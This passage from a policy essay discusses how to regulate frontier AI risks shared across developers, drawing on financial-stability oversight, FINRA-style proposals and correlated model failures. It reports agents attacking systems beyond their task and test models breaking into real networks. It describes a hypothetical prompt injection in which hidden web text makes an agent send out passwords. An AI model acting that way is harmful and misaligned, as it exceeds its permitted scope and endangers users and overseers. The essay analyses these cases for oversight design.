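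### The rules that already exist

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they will find and limit dangers, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect in 2027. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, making Illinois the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

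These duties apply to each company separately. The incident reports are the most useful part for understanding the industry as a whole, because an office that receives reports from several developers could notice the same failure at more than one of them.

The EU's AI Act places duties on each provider of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Although the term sounds closer to the Council's work, it refers to large-scale harm that comes from a very capable model and may spread through the products other companies build on it.

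One of those duties is to report serious incidents, and it has not worked smoothly. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two incidents from the spring and summer of 2026. OpenAI did not report the first, which involved RubyGems, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the second, a breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute thinks uncertainty over which incidents the law covers may be part of the reason. If so, what the regulator learns depends on how each company's lawyers interpret the definition of a serious incident.

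The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, evaluates models before release. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

On June 1, 2026, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. It set out a voluntary system in which developers give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the order to make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

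The same month, the government used much stronger tools. According to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's moves excessive. Informal negotiations later ended the restrictions. The episode showed that the government could hold back a model, which is a control action in Leveson's terms, but it had no defined limit to enforce because nobody had said in advance how dangerous a model had to be to justify restricting it.

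The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already coordinates risk management among its members, which include every major American laboratory except Elon Musk's. But as the lawyer Mark Thomas pointed out in Lawfare, it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

| Law or body | Status in early December 2026 | Main tool | One developer or several? |
|---|---|---|---|
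| California's SB 53 | In force | Published frameworks, incident reports | One, though the state hears from several |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports | One, though the state hears from several |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts in 2027 | Similar duties, with audits from 2028 | One |
| EU AI Act | In force | Duties on providers of the most capable models | One |
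| CAISI | Operating | Evaluations before release | One model at a time |
| June 2026 executive order | Issued | Voluntary early access | One model at a time |
| Frontier Model Forum | Operating | Shared practices | Several, but only volunteers |

Coverage is uneven even for single developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the state bills with the EU's approach and finds that governments still disagree on key definitions and on whom the rules should cover.

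### What AI could do to the financial system

The Council also works on AI, but it focuses on the financial system rather than on overseeing frontier AI developers. According to the FSOC minutes, Treasury official Christina Skinner told members in December 2025 that the Council's new AI working group would help member agencies use AI, identify rules that hinder responsible AI use by financial companies, and assess what AI investment and adoption mean for financial stability. Only the third objective is about risks, such as companies investing more in AI than customers end up using, and dependence on the same sources of credit, energy and supplies.

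Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the same meeting that a "short-sighted focus on safety at all costs" could keep finance from benefiting from AI, and he urged the agencies to remove rules that discourage experiments with it. According to the U.S. Treasury, it and the Council had held four roundtables with industry by July 2026. Participants at the May roundtable discussed fraud, access to AI for smaller institutions, and who is liable when an AI agent makes a purchase (U.S. Treasury Department, 2026). These are sensible topics for financial regulators, but none of them concerns how AI developers affect one another.

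Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In August 2026 he wrote to the G20's finance ministers that frontier AI could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", according to Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026). He was particularly worried about the few outside companies that supply services to much of the financial system. If hundreds of banks use the same software and an AI model finds a flaw in it, an attacker could attack many of them in the same week.

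In his letter, Bailey asked financial companies to prepare to recover from attacks. He also asked governments to prioritize the safe release of AI models, according to the Financial Stability Board's (2026) summary. The second request went beyond finance, because banks can't control which models developers release. But the Board has no authority over developers and said only that it was looking at what it could do within its mandate.

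The two kinds of risk overlap because an attacker will probably choose the developer with the weakest safeguards, so a race between developers that weakens safeguards also endangers banks. The two risks still need different controllers. A bank regulator can require backup systems at every bank without affecting the race. Banks would still have old software even if another body slowed the race.

Amodei (2026) gives a reason to think that some weaknesses are common to the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own, and that every developer should act as if this one had happened to it. If these incidents have a common cause, the companies share a weakness that nobody could see in one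 company's reports. The companies may instead have made separate mistakes that look alike, and someone would need access to all the companies to find out which explanation is right.

### Copying the brokers' regulator

The plan that gained the most support in 2026 was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organization for American securities brokers. FINRA is a nonprofit funded by the industry and supervised by the SEC. Thomas proposed an AI version in April, and Google published its own proposal in June. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, endorsed the idea in an essay in July.

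Hassabis's essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body that developers would at first use voluntarily. They would share each new model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would eventually write tests that developers had not seen, so that they could not train their models to pass them.

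Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, which the body would define by scores on tests it kept up to date. He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the developers if the situation became serious enough. This part of his plan most clearly treats the developers as a group, but he does not say who would order the slowdown or on what evidence.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) describes the institution in more detail and calls it a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Independent directors and industry representatives would share the board. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department might supervise it. Before releasing a major new model, a developer would attest that it had followed its own published framework, and an independent auditor would check these attestations once a year.

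Under such an audit, two developers with very different safety limits could both pass if each kept its own promises. Google sees this as a first stage, before the FARO has common standards to audit against. Auditors would send their reports to the FARO in confidence, after giving the company a chance to fix any problems. The public would learn little, but the FARO would have every developer's report, which is the feedback a controller of cross-developer risk would need. Google says the FARO could address "coordination problems" in the industry but does not explain how.

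Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to the Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. Officials hoped it would satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by the government's improvised interventions. In July the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. Officials had not decided who would fund the regulator, what tests it would run or what the SEC would do.

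Bloomberg's account mentions no role for the Council, although Bessent chairs it. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) briefly dismisses committees like the Council, saying they "have proved cumbersome", and the Council's record largely supports this.

The idea had unusually broad backing. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI praised Hassabis's plan, as did Musk, and even David Sacks, a Trump adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, saw merit in it. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). As of early December, there was no public sign that this would happen, and no further news of the plan Bessent had worked on.

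### Who pays the examiner

The most common criticism concerns industry funding. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare an industry-funded examiner to the credit rating agencies before 2008. Companies that issued securities paid the agencies to grade those securities, so an agency that gave low grades risked losing business.

FINRA's record gives the critics some support. Kahn reports that a former head of enforcement there called its fines too low and said some large brokers found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it is not neutral, but the absence of any restricted brokers still needs explaining.

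Thomas proposes charging the companies that supply computing power. They would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its money. This would weaken the link between payment and examination but not remove it, because Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and build AI models. He also proposes a board on which independent members outnumber industry members by two or three, as at FINRA, where the count is 12 to 10. A new independent member would need the support of a majority of the industry members and a majority of the sitting independent members. This would let the industry members block candidates they consider incompetent, but also those they consider too strict.

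Nguyen and colleagues would separate funding by purpose. Developers could pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of deciding what "safe" means, and independent institutions would run the tests. Developers would also have to commit both money and access to their models, including those used only internally, in the same multiyear agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This addresses the conflict of interest more directly than an independent board majority does, but someone outside the industry would have to pay for setting the standards.

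Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer is paid roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, the Council's entire $9.3 million budget for fiscal 2027 would pay for nine engineers and leave almost nothing for computers. Industry money may be the only realistic way to get enough expertise soon, so the rules governing that money matter more than whether to accept it.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts self-regulation only as one part of AI oversight. He worries about a system that protects a few established companies at the public's expense. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary participation but wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the process compulsory. Hassabis sets no date for that step.

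### Whether the Constitution allows it

The legal criticism is that a private body would be using public power. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA already violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs how federal officers are chosen. FINRA's staff enforce federal law, but neither the President nor the Senate had any part in choosing them. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made this argument in a pending case. This is his view of how the courts should rule, and FINRA continues to operate.

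The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, published a more moderate version. Courts have let private bodies help regulate as long as public officials make the final decisions. In a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC reviewed the decision. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would have comparable power over a developer.

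More government review makes the body slower, and speed was a main reason for making it private. The Cato article traces this problem through FINRA's history. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, described government power as a shotgun that should stay "behind the door". Congress expanded the SEC's authority in 1975 after self-regulation had left gaps, and the SEC now approves or reviews much of what FINRA does.

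Thomas accepts the need for a strong supervisor. In his design, a government agency would approve every rule, hear appeals and be able to enforce the rules itself. That largely meets the Cato article's concern, but it does not answer Morgan's. Thomas would let only the board remove its members, because the President can now dismiss the heads of supposedly independent agencies at will. This arrangement would protect the board from politics, but it is also the one most likely to draw a challenge under the Appointments Clause.

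### Whether the form fits

FINRA examines brokers under rules developed over decades, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that AI has no settled method for measuring danger. Models soon get nearly every question on a test right, and developers keep changing the models after testing. FINRA's examiners never discover anything useful to a foreign army, but an AI examiner might find that a model can break into a power grid. A body with early access to every frontier model would therefore be a prime target for spies.

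The Cato article proposes splitting the job between private evaluators, with one handling cybersecurity under the federal cybersecurity agency and another handling biological risks under the health department. CAISI would set minimum standards for all evaluators. The evaluators would compete to develop better tests, and a model built for a single purpose would not undergo irrelevant ones.

This would probably improve the testing of each danger. It would do much less to address cross-developer risk, because it divides responsibility by subject, much as American financial regulation was divided before 2008. The cybersecurity evaluator would know that three developers had cut their cyber tests, and the biology evaluator would know that the same three had cut their biology tests, but neither would be responsible for finding out why. CAISI could do that if Congress gave it the duty.

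A single AI oversight body modeled on FINRA would not necessarily do better. FINRA's predecessor oversaw brokers for decades before the 2008 financial crisis, and Congress still created the Council afterward to monitor the whole financial system.

Thomas's version includes two features that would help. Safety officers from different developers would form a standing committee that could report directly to the board when several of them had seen the same problem. The supervising agency could also tell the body to write a rule on a particular subject by a legal deadline, and could impose its own rule if the result was inadequate, which the Council cannot do under Section 120.

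Most of Thomas's proposal would require an act of Congress. He suggests that in the meantime the President could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilization, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers.

### Speed limits in law

In June 2026 Amodei compared AI models to airplanes and argued for a public regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests aircraft before they can fly. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the laboratories' leaders disagreed mainly over whether a federal agency should be able to block releases from its first day, as Amodei wanted, or begin with voluntary participation, as Hassabis preferred. Under OpenAI's plan, also from June, CAISI would evaluate models but could not block them (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

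In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and accept evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees. Amodei had earlier compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some evaluators. The government could also block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

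The waiting period is meant to address the worry that AI is speeding up its own development. If a developer needs 120 days to build each generation of models, a 75-day wait between generations delays the third from day 360 to day 510. If AI help cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would delay the third from day 90 to day 240. A fixed wait therefore slows development proportionally more as development gets faster, which is when safety researchers would most need the time.

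A legally required wait would also affect the race between developers. A developer that waits 75 days alone gives its rivals a 75-day advantage, but if all of them must wait, none gains an advantage. The regulator would still need a definition of "much stronger", and developers would have reason to release models that fall just short of it. Foreign developers not covered by the law would not have to wait. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

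Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the pace of development tends to favor whichever company is ahead. By November Amodei was asking for legislation, which partly answers Karpf's objection because Congress, rather than Anthropic, would set the limit. Sacks, who had liked the FINRA idea, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei's text is an early outline that Congress would have to turn into a bill.

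### Companies or models

All of these plans need a rule for deciding which developers they cover. Google and Thomas would at first cover any developer that has used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, and later replace that threshold with a test of what models can do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should instead cover large companies, such as those that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. They estimated that five to ten American firms were building frontier models.

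Their main evidence is o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024 and had trained to reason before answering. It performed better when it had more computing power to use while answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold for training compute, so a law that counted only training compute would not have covered it.

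The computing power used in training is also hard to count. Developers often restart a failed run from an earlier point. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice, and whether to include the computing power that one model uses to produce training data for another. Two states might decide differently, and a developer could arrange its accounts to stay under the threshold.

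Regulating the company would avoid much of this and would also cover dangers that are not properties of any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention sabotage of safety systems by employees and the handling of secret research methods. Bank examiners similarly look at the whole bank, not just one type of loan.

A spending threshold can also miss developers that build capable models with less money. According to Claims Journal, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model in July 2026 that rivaled more expensive American ones. A small developer with an efficient method might do the same. Thomas would let the regulator add companies case by case if they had clearly organized themselves to escape the rules. New York already takes a partly company-based approach with its $500 million revenue threshold, and Anthropic has also proposed financial thresholds.

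The choice resembles the Council's debate over whether to regulate companies or activities, but a law covering five to ten developers could include nearly all American frontier AI development. A covered company therefore could not complain, as the four designated nonbanks could, that its main rivals had been left out. The regulator could also compare all the developers' reports, but only if someone were assigned to read them together.

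### When competitors agree to slow down

Without a public body, developers that want to end a race have to talk to one another, and antitrust law makes that risky. A company may decide alone to spend two more months on tests, but if competitors agree to do so together, their customers can claim that the companies have illegally limited what they sell.

Amodei published his essay on September 12, 2026, and Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman all publicly supported it the same day. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. As Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, they argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than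 they would have under competition, and that this lowers the value of a subscription.

The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement. Three executives publicly approving of a fourth's essay is thin evidence, unless they also settled who would slow down, by how much and when. Amodei himself had written that some kinds of coordination would need government support, and he asked for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. The plaintiffs may quote that remark, although he was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, which need not involve limiting products. No ruling had been reported by early December.

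The suit can discourage cooperation even if it fails, because a company's lawyers may advise against any meeting that could become evidence. In the same month, a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) urged all frontier laboratories to do what the plaintiffs object to and immediately negotiate a joint pacing framework, with outsiders to verify it.

Government action would avoid most of the antitrust problem, and the plaintiffs seem to agree. They do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer said the danger was leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" among powerful companies. Hassabis's standards body could also be accused of violating antitrust law if it coordinated a slowdown without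 legal authority, so Thomas wants Congress to write an antitrust exception into the law that creates it.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell developers which safety problems they may discuss, such as a flaw that one of them has found in a method they all use, but guidance could not make a reluctant competitor slow down. A regulator with legal authority could set the same waiting period for every developer, without the developers having to agree among themselves.

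## What a body responsible for AI risk across developers would need

AI developers can create a danger together by racing one another, but also by training on much of the same text, depending on the same software, and hiring the same firms to test their models. A body responsible for AI risk across developers would have to monitor all of these. It would also need some powers that Congress never gave the Council, and others that the Council had but rarely used.

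### How trouble can reach several developers at once

Models from different companies can have the same weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The models tended to be wrong about the same questions and in the same direction. Possible causes include overlapping training data and similarities in design and in training on human feedback. Some answers may have leaked into the training data, which makes the exact figures less certain.

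Different models' programming errors overlap too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that when 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems, programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. A bank that uses one developer's model to check another's work may therefore get less protection than it expects. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that counting providers can overstate how diverse a group of models is.

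The size of the problem is open to argument. According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), whether models agree "too much" depends on how often independent models would agree, and on which models and questions the researcher includes. If every model finds the same questions hard, their errors will overlap even if they share no hidden flaw. Bad forecasts and faulty programs are also different from safety failures. The experiments are a good reason to look for shared safety weaknesses, but they don't show how common those are.

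Suppliers are a second channel through which risk can spread. LiteLLM is an open-source tool that many AI developers use. In October 2026 an attacker published a version of it that stole passwords and other credentials. Users downloaded that version about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was online (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of publishing it, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen logins gave access to. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that an earlier attack through the same tool lasted 40 minutes but exposed an estimated 2,500 organizations. The security firm that made the estimate said it still needed independent verification.

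AI developers also supply financial firms. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) expected Britain to designate major AI providers as critical suppliers to finance by the end of 2026, which would bring them partly under financial regulation. Designation could help protect banks from a developer's failure, but it would do little about weaknesses that developers pass to one another.

Developers also share testers. In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests at Irregular, a small Israeli company. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left it on. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, pointed out that the four developers' apparent loss of control over their models was largely one problem at one supplier. Few companies can do this kind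 of work, according to 凤凰网's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's reporting. If one company's tests miss a problem, several developers' safety claims could therefore have the same gap.

A race to release models first can shorten every developer's tests even when nothing has failed. It also leaves developers less time to check their suppliers or repeat an outside tester's work, which makes the other dangers harder to catch.

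### Why adding agents does not dilute a common fault

Companies increasingly run many AI agents, which are models that take actions such as moving money or changing software. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that a large number of agents is no safer than a few when they all run on the same model, even if one agent's mistake matters less. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper presents their own views.

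In the example, each agent loses an average of 0.15 per period through independent mistakes. In 3% of periods, a fault in the shared model adds 1 to every agent's loss. Each agent's average loss per period is therefore 0.15 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.18.

The average loss over the worst 5% of periods shows how bad losses can get. With a very large number of agents, the loss from independent mistakes evens out to about 0.15 in every period. The worst 5% of periods then includes every period with the common fault, and these make up three-fifths of it. The average loss over the worst 5% is therefore 0.15 + (0.03/0.05) × 1 = 0.75, which is about four times the ordinary average, and adding more agents can't lower it further.

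The general formula is μ + Mp/(1 − τ), where μ is the average loss from independent mistakes, M is the loss from the common fault, p is the chance of that fault, and 1 − τ is the share of periods that count as the worst. It applies when p is no larger than 1 − τ. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers for illustration, so the result describes how the risk behaves but does not estimate its size.

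The theorem is about one model, but the same arithmetic shows how a second developer could reduce the risk. Suppose half the agents switch to another developer's model, which has equally rare but unrelated faults. One fault now causes an average loss of 0.5 across the group instead of 1, and the average loss over the worst 5% of periods falls from 0.75 to about 0.66. If both models have the same fault, that average stays at 0.75. A customer can't tell these cases apart by counting suppliers, so someone has to compare the models.

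Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this risk and that the remedy is to limit dependence on any single model beforehand. Their argument is most convincing for irreversible harm. If a fault's damage is slow or reversible, detecting the fault early at one developer can still protect another developer's customers.

### Mehta's proposal for an early warning system

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes a system for finding such problems and acting on them. The system borrows from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. It would start with the models that developers use inside their own companies, because these are often the most capable and the least regulated.

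A developer's own testers, an outside researcher or a government evaluator could report a dangerous capability, a sign that a model was escaping control, a security breach, or a hidden flaw such as a backdoor. A government coordinator would judge how serious the report was, check whether other developers had reported anything similar, and send it to one of four expert groups. The groups would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each would have a plan ready, such as one for disconnecting a model from a network, and could take an extreme case to the National Security Council.

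Mehta suggests that in the United States, the Commerce Department's export control bureau receive the reports and CAISI evaluate them. Neither can require developers to report incidents, so he would begin with a voluntary pilot.

The second part of the design uses three measures to decide how tightly a developer must control a model. "Effective compute-at-risk" estimates how much damage the model could do if it misbehaved:

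ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning how many people and systems it can affect. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry.

Mehta gives the example of an imaginary Model X, which took 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Its autonomy is about 0.70 but could be as high as 0.85, and its reach is about 0.15 but could be as high as 0.25. Multiplying the training compute by the best estimates of autonomy and reach gives a compute-at-risk of 3.15 × 10^25. The regulator would use the top of each range, which gives about 6.4 × 10^25 and puts Model X in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. A developer that discloses less would get wider ranges and therefore face stricter rules.

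Mehta attributes the wide range for autonomy to the developer's failure to explain fully which tools the model can use. But on his own figures, a full explanation would not be enough to rule out the strictest tier. With autonomy fixed at 0.70, reach could still be as high as 0.25, which gives 5.25 × 10^25, within that tier. With reach fixed at 0.15, even the highest value for autonomy, 0.85, gives about 3.8 × 10^25, well below the tier's threshold. The formula could therefore be used to tell a developer which missing fact matters most.

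The second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each evaluator's hours (h) are multiplied by a weight for independence (i) and a weight for access to the model (a), and the results are added up:

CRTH = sum of h × i × a

| Who tested Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
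| Outside testers under contract | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The minimum for the strictest tier is 1,000, so Model X needs another 412. The developer's own team would need more than 1,370 hours to make that up. The government institute would need 1,030 hours with its present access, but only 412 if it could examine the model's internals. Under these weights, a developer could save a lot of testing time by giving independent evaluators better access.

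The third measure, the alignment robustness score, rates how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, from 0 to 1. Model X scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, because its behavior gets worse during long tasks. The developer would have to restrict the model's network access and stop it from changing the company's software until an outside audit. The developer also could not give the model more users or tools before further independent tests.

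Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index for the whole industry. It would track the growth of the most important developers' combined compute-at-risk, along with benchmark scores and reports of models crossing danger thresholds. If the index rose quickly, the coordinator would have to decide publicly whether to tighten the rules for everyone. The coordinator could choose not to, but it would have to give reasons, much as the British committee must when it sets its capital buffer.

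The index scores autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leader, so its main part could miss a race in which every developer gives its models more freedom at once. Suppose the most autonomous model scores 1 and a rival scores 0.8. If both companies double their models' autonomy, the scores are still 1 and 0.8, and the combined compute-at-risk does not change. The benchmark scores might show the increase, but measuring autonomy on a fixed scale would be safer.

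Mehta would also designate "systemically important AI institutions", whose failure or compromise could harm the wider AI industry. They would face stricter requirements based on the whole company as well as on each model. This power would be similar to the Council's power over nonbanks and could lead to the same disputes. A law covering every large developer would mostly avoid those disputes.

Nobody has tested Mehta's system. His paper contains no experiments, and he describes the thresholds and weights as placeholders. He proposes simulated emergencies to test whether the system speeds up the response, which would be a sensible first step. Until then, the proposal is best read as a list of things worth measuring.

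### Seven requirements from the Council's record

A controller needs a goal, feedback, an accurate model of the process it controls, and control actions. The Council had some of each, and its history suggests seven requirements for an AI body that are more specific than these four.

Congress should set the body's goal in law. The Dodd-Frank Act gave the Council no measure of an acceptable risk, and in 2026 its members proposed counting obstacles to economic growth as a source of instability. An AI body could similarly drift toward promoting the industry. Mehta notes that the government already shifted CAISI's focus toward standards and innovation in 2025. A narrower goal might be to find dangers that affect more than one frontier developer and make sure every affected developer deals with them. A narrow goal can become outdated, though, and Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argue in *On the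 use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that goals for system-wide regulation are very hard to define except in abstract terms. Congress could set the goal and let the body revise its measures every year.

The body also needs comparable data from every developer and from their main suppliers and testers. If they reported regularly in a standard format, it would not need a special reason to request data, as the Office of Financial Research needed with Archegos. Ball (2025) opposes a central regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, but still thinks developers need an intermediary, because antitrust law makes it risky for them to share information directly.

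The data would list unrepaired weaknesses at every leading developer, so spies and criminals would want to steal it. Mehta would limit reports to evidence about capabilities and security, and leave out the models themselves and users' data. The body would also have to be careful when using AI to analyze the reports. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that if financial authorities rely on the same AI system as the companies they oversee, they may discover a shared weakness only after a crisis. An AI regulator would probably use AI from the developers it regulates, so it should check important conclusions with several different models and with human experts.

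Some of the body's decisions must be binding. The Council never finished its one Section 120 recommendation, and the SEC could have refused to follow it. An AI body should be able to order every covered developer to test for a particular weakness, restrict a feature or delay a release. It should usually specify the result and let each developer choose how to achieve it, because if every developer had to install the same safeguard, a flaw in that safeguard would become a new shared weakness.

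Automatic thresholds would keep members from putting off a decision. The Council had almost complete discretion after 2014 and made no designations. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act combines automatic thresholds with discretion. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and regulators can also designate a model below that threshold.

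Companies learn to stay under thresholds. Banks, for example, used their own risk models to make their assets look safer, so under the latest Basel rules a bank's own calculation can't be lower than 72.5% of the standard one. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's model gives 50, the bank must use 72.5. Mehta suggests a similar minimum for compute-at-risk. It would be reasonable for thresholds to trigger tests and a public decision, and for officials to keep discretion over any action that would take a product off the market.

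The body's deadlines would have to be short enough for AI incidents. A Section 120 recommendation takes months, while the LiteLLM attacker was using stolen logins within hours. Fast containment is possible. In a separate incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute stopped its tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of detecting unusual activity, according to OpenAI. An AI body would need officials who could issue a temporary order the same day, without a vote. Such orders will sometimes be wrong, so they should expire after perhaps two weeks unless the full board renews them.

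Independence is harder to secure. The Treasury Secretary can block any designation by the Council, and the Treasury has proposed cutting more than half the staff of the Office of Financial Research. An AI body would be more stable if its board members had fixed terms and its funding came from a fee on developers that neither the developers nor a cabinet secretary could reduce. It would also need its own technical staff, because *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found many questions about the independence of outside evaluators and the science behind their tests. But voters have little control over an independent board that makes bad decisions. Legal protection for the board may also be weaker than it appears, now that the President can dismiss agency heads.

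Finally, developers need a way to challenge the body in court. MetLife won its case 15 months after the Council designated it, partly because the Council had not followed its own guidance or estimated the losses it feared. An AI body should publish its method, explain its orders and give a range for the harm it expects. Fifteen months would be too long in AI, because a model might be obsolete before the judge ruled. Congress could keep an order in force during a challenge but require a decision within, say, 30 days. A wrong order would still cost the developer a month of sales, and the judge would have little time to understand a technical dispute.

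### The same weakness at two developers in one week

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell AI agents that can browse the web and log in to customers' accounts. On Monday, Alder's testers discover that text hidden on a web page can trick its agent into sending out saved passwords. On Thursday, an outside researcher finds the same problem in Birch's agent. Cedar's agent has it too, but nobody at Cedar has tested for it.

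| | Without a cross-developer body | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alder knows about its own agent | Alder must report within a day |
| Thursday | Birch and the researcher know about Birch's agent | Birch must report within a day |
| Friday | Nobody may know about both | The body sees the match and orders every developer to test within 48 hours |
| Sunday | Cedar may still know nothing | Cedar finds the flaw and reports it |
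| Who can restrict Cedar's agent? | Cedar | Cedar, or the body by temporary order |

Without the body, Alder has good reasons to repair its agent quietly. A public warning could help attackers and embarrass the company. Alder might tell its rivals through the Frontier Model Forum, but it does not have to. California's law requires a developer to report a serious incident within 15 days, but a flaw that has not harmed anyone may not count as one. CAISI could test Cedar's agent if Cedar agreed, but it could not order a repair.

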